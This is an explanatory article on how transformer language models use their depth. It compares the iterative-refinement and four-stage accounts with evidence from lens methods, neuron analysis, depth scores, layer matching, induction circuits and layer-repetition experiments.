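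Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's perplexity generally fell from one layer to the next, including in the early layers. When the hidden state is translated by this lens, the first half of a model gradually improves the prediction, as expected under iterative inference. The logit lens doesn't translate the hidden state, and with it the same layers seem to prepare features that have little effect on the prediction yet.

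#### Prediction ensembling

The evidence for the third stage comes from how individual feed-forward neurons change the tokens' logits. Most neurons affect many tokens slightly. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, such as words ending in "-ing", and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few. The effects of both kinds have high kurtosis, meaning a few extreme values, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

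Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models and were most common at about 85 percent of the depth. The KL divergence from the final prediction fell most sharply where the number of prediction neurons rose. In the better Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25 percent were suppression neurons, five to eight times the shares in GPT-2.

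These two curves are not fully independent, because both rely on the unembedding. The neuron count uses it to identify what a neuron promotes, and the KL divergence uses it to decode the hidden state. If a middle layer stores its prediction in another format, both methods will miss it. The curves may therefore coincide because the model adopts the output format at that point, and it may begin to form the prediction earlier.

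Lad and colleagues also tested whether such neurons work as a group. They trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and they did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes that used several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. But a classifier usually does better with more inputs, so this result shows that the neurons hold different information, not that the model combines it in this way.

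#### Residual sharpening

In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. The norm of the feed-forward outputs also grows, peaking just before the end in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers remove features that are no longer needed and lower the probability of unlikely tokens, which sharpens the distribution.

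However, suppression doesn't always sharpen a distribution. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward sublayers in Chinchilla 7B lowered the logit of the leading token, which usually flattens the distribution. The conference version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls the fourth stage "residual calibration" instead, which seems a better name because it covers adjustments in both directions. Its abstract also presents the four stages as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier version presented them as a framework.

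Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may contribute to several stages. Their curves are averages, so individual tokens may not follow them. They also don't know what causes the differences between models.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If later layers build on the results of earlier ones, a problem with more steps should need more layers. An attention sublayer can only use the output of earlier layers, so a model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to get 7 before it can double it. Csordás and colleagues looked for this relationship between steps and layers in Llama models and didn't find it.

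One test replaces a single token's hidden state after a given layer with an average taken over many problems, leaves all other positions alone, and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. If the change is small, the model no longer needs the information at that position. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in a multi-step arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and erasing them after that had little effect. If the model did the steps in order across its layers, the numbers for the last step should have mattered at deeper layers than those for the first. The results for a question with two steps of factual recall were less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect.

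To test more problems, they defined a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) measures how strongly layer l affects later layers and outputs at future positions. The score is the average depth of the layers that matter. If three layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, it is 1.67, and if the order is reversed, it is 2.33. Csordás and colleagues computed it for competition mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and for factual questions with different numbers of steps, with 20 examples of each kind. The score didn't rise with either.

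They conclude that the models process everything with a fixed amount of computation and don't break problems into parts. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Both tests mainly track information that moves between positions, so neither would show much if a model collected everything it needed at the last position by the middle layers and combined it there afterwards. On the mathematics problems, difficulty is also only a proxy for the number of steps in a single pass. If the solution contains written steps, the model can read earlier results from the text instead of using extra layers to compute them.

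Models can use deeper layers for later steps, at least in small experiments. Csordás and colleagues found this when they trained transformers from scratch on generated mathematics problems and repeated the erasure test on four examples. A fine-tuned Llama did not do this on most of the examples they tried.

The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers at different depths, and in models trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. Predicting the questions may take up capacity, because their wording is largely arbitrary. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy was 36 percent if it had also learned to predict the questions and 63 percent if it hadn't. For an ordinary transformer, the figures were 41 and 48 percent. Four examples are very few, but the result suggests that the training objective partly determines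 how large models use their depth.

### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tend to perform better among 132 open models, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. The extra layers could be doing something that a shallower model can't, or doing the same work in smaller steps.

To find out, Csordás and colleagues used two models with the same tokenizer, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's. They measured its error as

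‖h(large) − F · h(small)‖ / ‖h(large)‖,

where F is the map. If the larger model did new work in its extra layers, the smaller model should have no good match for them. Instead, each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth. The middle of one matched the middle of the other, and the same was true near the beginning and the end. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers.

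The result fits iterative inference, in which a deeper model takes more and smaller steps. It fits the four stages just as well. If both models first join tokens, then work out meanings, then form predictions, their layers should also match at the same relative depth. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, but it is evidence against the idea that a deeper model adds a new kind of work after the shallower model's last stage.

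It is less convincing as evidence that the larger model does nothing new. A layer can be easier to predict than its neighbours and still have a large part that no map predicts, and any new work would be in that part. The measure also gives the most weight to the dimensions with the largest values. Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions can dominate the hidden states of Pythia 12B, so a map could have a low error but miss small differences that affect the answer.

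### Computations that need several layers in order

The clearest evidence against pure refinement comes from circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. A well-known example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. It lets a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Barry Walsh" and later "Barry" again, the circuit works roughly as follows:

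1. At the first "Walsh", a head in an early layer records that the previous token was "Barry".
2. At the second "Barry", a head in a later layer searches for a position that has such a record.
3. The later head finds "Walsh" and raises its logit.

The early head doesn't itself improve the prediction at the second "Barry". The information it stores is useful only because a later head uses it, and the two heads wouldn't work in the reverse order. They do different work, even if the later head also counts as refining the prediction.

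Csordás and colleagues looked for layers that depend on each other in this way. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, strong effects on later positions appeared in only a few pairs of layers, which were not always close together. They interpret these as circuits that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads.

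Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also show one layer building on another's result. On a two-step question, the model reached the intermediate answer, "Mars", before the final answer, "red". Replacing the unspoken intermediate answer in such questions often changed the final answer to match. This is consistent with the flat depth scores, because a model that can combine two facts may still not use more layers for a question that needs four.

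### Why late layers may contribute little

Neither account fully explains why the second half of the model has so little influence on later computation. Part of the reason may be that the running sum grows across layers, which makes its direction harder for late layers to change. Csordás and colleagues point out that training could compensate with larger weights in late layers, but that most models use weight decay, which discourages large weights.

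Layers' outputs would have to grow with depth to stay the same size relative to the sum they are added to. In a rough calculation, if each layer adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the sum and at right angles to it, the sum grows by about 4.4 percent per layer (a factor of √1.09), and the outputs have to grow at the same rate. They would be about 6 times as long after 40 layers as at the start, and about 31 times as long after 80. If the outputs stayed the same length, their size relative to the sum would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of depth.

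Under this explanation, the change should be gradual. If outputs have constant length, a layer's relative contribution falls from about 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50. But in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that contributions stayed fairly steady through the first half before the sharp drop near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers. Training had evidently compensated for the growing sum in the first 40 layers. The growth may explain why compensating became harder after that, but not why the change was so sudden or why it came at the depth where the prediction starts to converge.

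Training models that differ only in how they normalize or add up layer outputs would test the explanation directly. One such change is Kimi K3's attention residuals, which are designed to avoid diluting what each layer adds. If late layers in models with these changes become important to the layers after them, dilution was probably limiting their effect. If they still only adjust the current prediction, the training objective is more likely the cause.

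### Running layers twice

Repeating a layer is a fairly direct test of refinement. If a layer moves the hidden state towards a better prediction, applying it again should often move the state further in the same direction. Lad and colleagues tested this without retraining by running each layer in a block of five neighbouring layers twice in a row. For a block covering layers 5 to 9, the order would be 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10.

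Repeating layers in the second half of the model consistently gave the final prediction lower entropy than in the intact model. Repeating earlier layers had less of this effect. Benchmark performance also improved when the repeated block was about 80 to 90 percent of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues tentatively attribute this improvement to clearer predictions.

Lower entropy is weak evidence by itself, because doubling a layer's output can lower entropy without adding any information about the answer. If layer 3 of the "Paris" model adds (0, 1) twice, the final state is (0.5, 4). The probability of "Paris" rises from 0.77 to 0.86, and entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.48. The probability of "Rome" falls from 0.17 to 0.12, so the prediction is worse if "Rome" is the right answer.

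The benchmark gains are therefore more informative, but they have a simple explanation. On a multiple-choice test such as HellaSwag, repeating a layer can change which answer the model picks if it gives more weight to late contributions that favour the right one. This is a kind of refinement, but it may be closer to amplifying an existing signal than to taking a new step.

In *Programs-of-Layers*, running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3 8B twice improved accuracy, which fits either explanation. In the same model, repeating a block that included layers on both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Iterative inference doesn't predict that, since a second pass through layers that do similar work shouldn't ruin their result. The collapse is easier to understand if layer 6 marks the boundary between two stages, because the early layers would then be receiving hidden states that the model had already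 converted for a different kind of processing.

### What would separate the accounts

Weaker versions of the refinement and stage views are compatible, because neighbouring layers can do overlapping work within a stage while distant layers do different work. The running sum can make late layers weak under either view, since it affects how much a layer can change the hidden state, not what the layer computes. The remaining disagreement is whether the work changes gradually with depth or at definite points.

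Swapping layers that are further apart would help show whether the layers' work changes gradually or in stages. Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbours, and both accounts predict that most such swaps do little harm. If the work changes gradually, the damage should grow steadily with the distance between the two layers. If there are stages, layers 10 and 14 might be easy to exchange while layers 14 and 18 are not, although both pairs are four layers apart. The experiment would have to rescale each layer's output to suit its new position, because an early layer's output would otherwise be too small to have much effect on the larger sum in later layers. It should also measure the damage both for individual tokens and on average, since a boundary that comes at a different depth for each token would look like a gradual change in the average.
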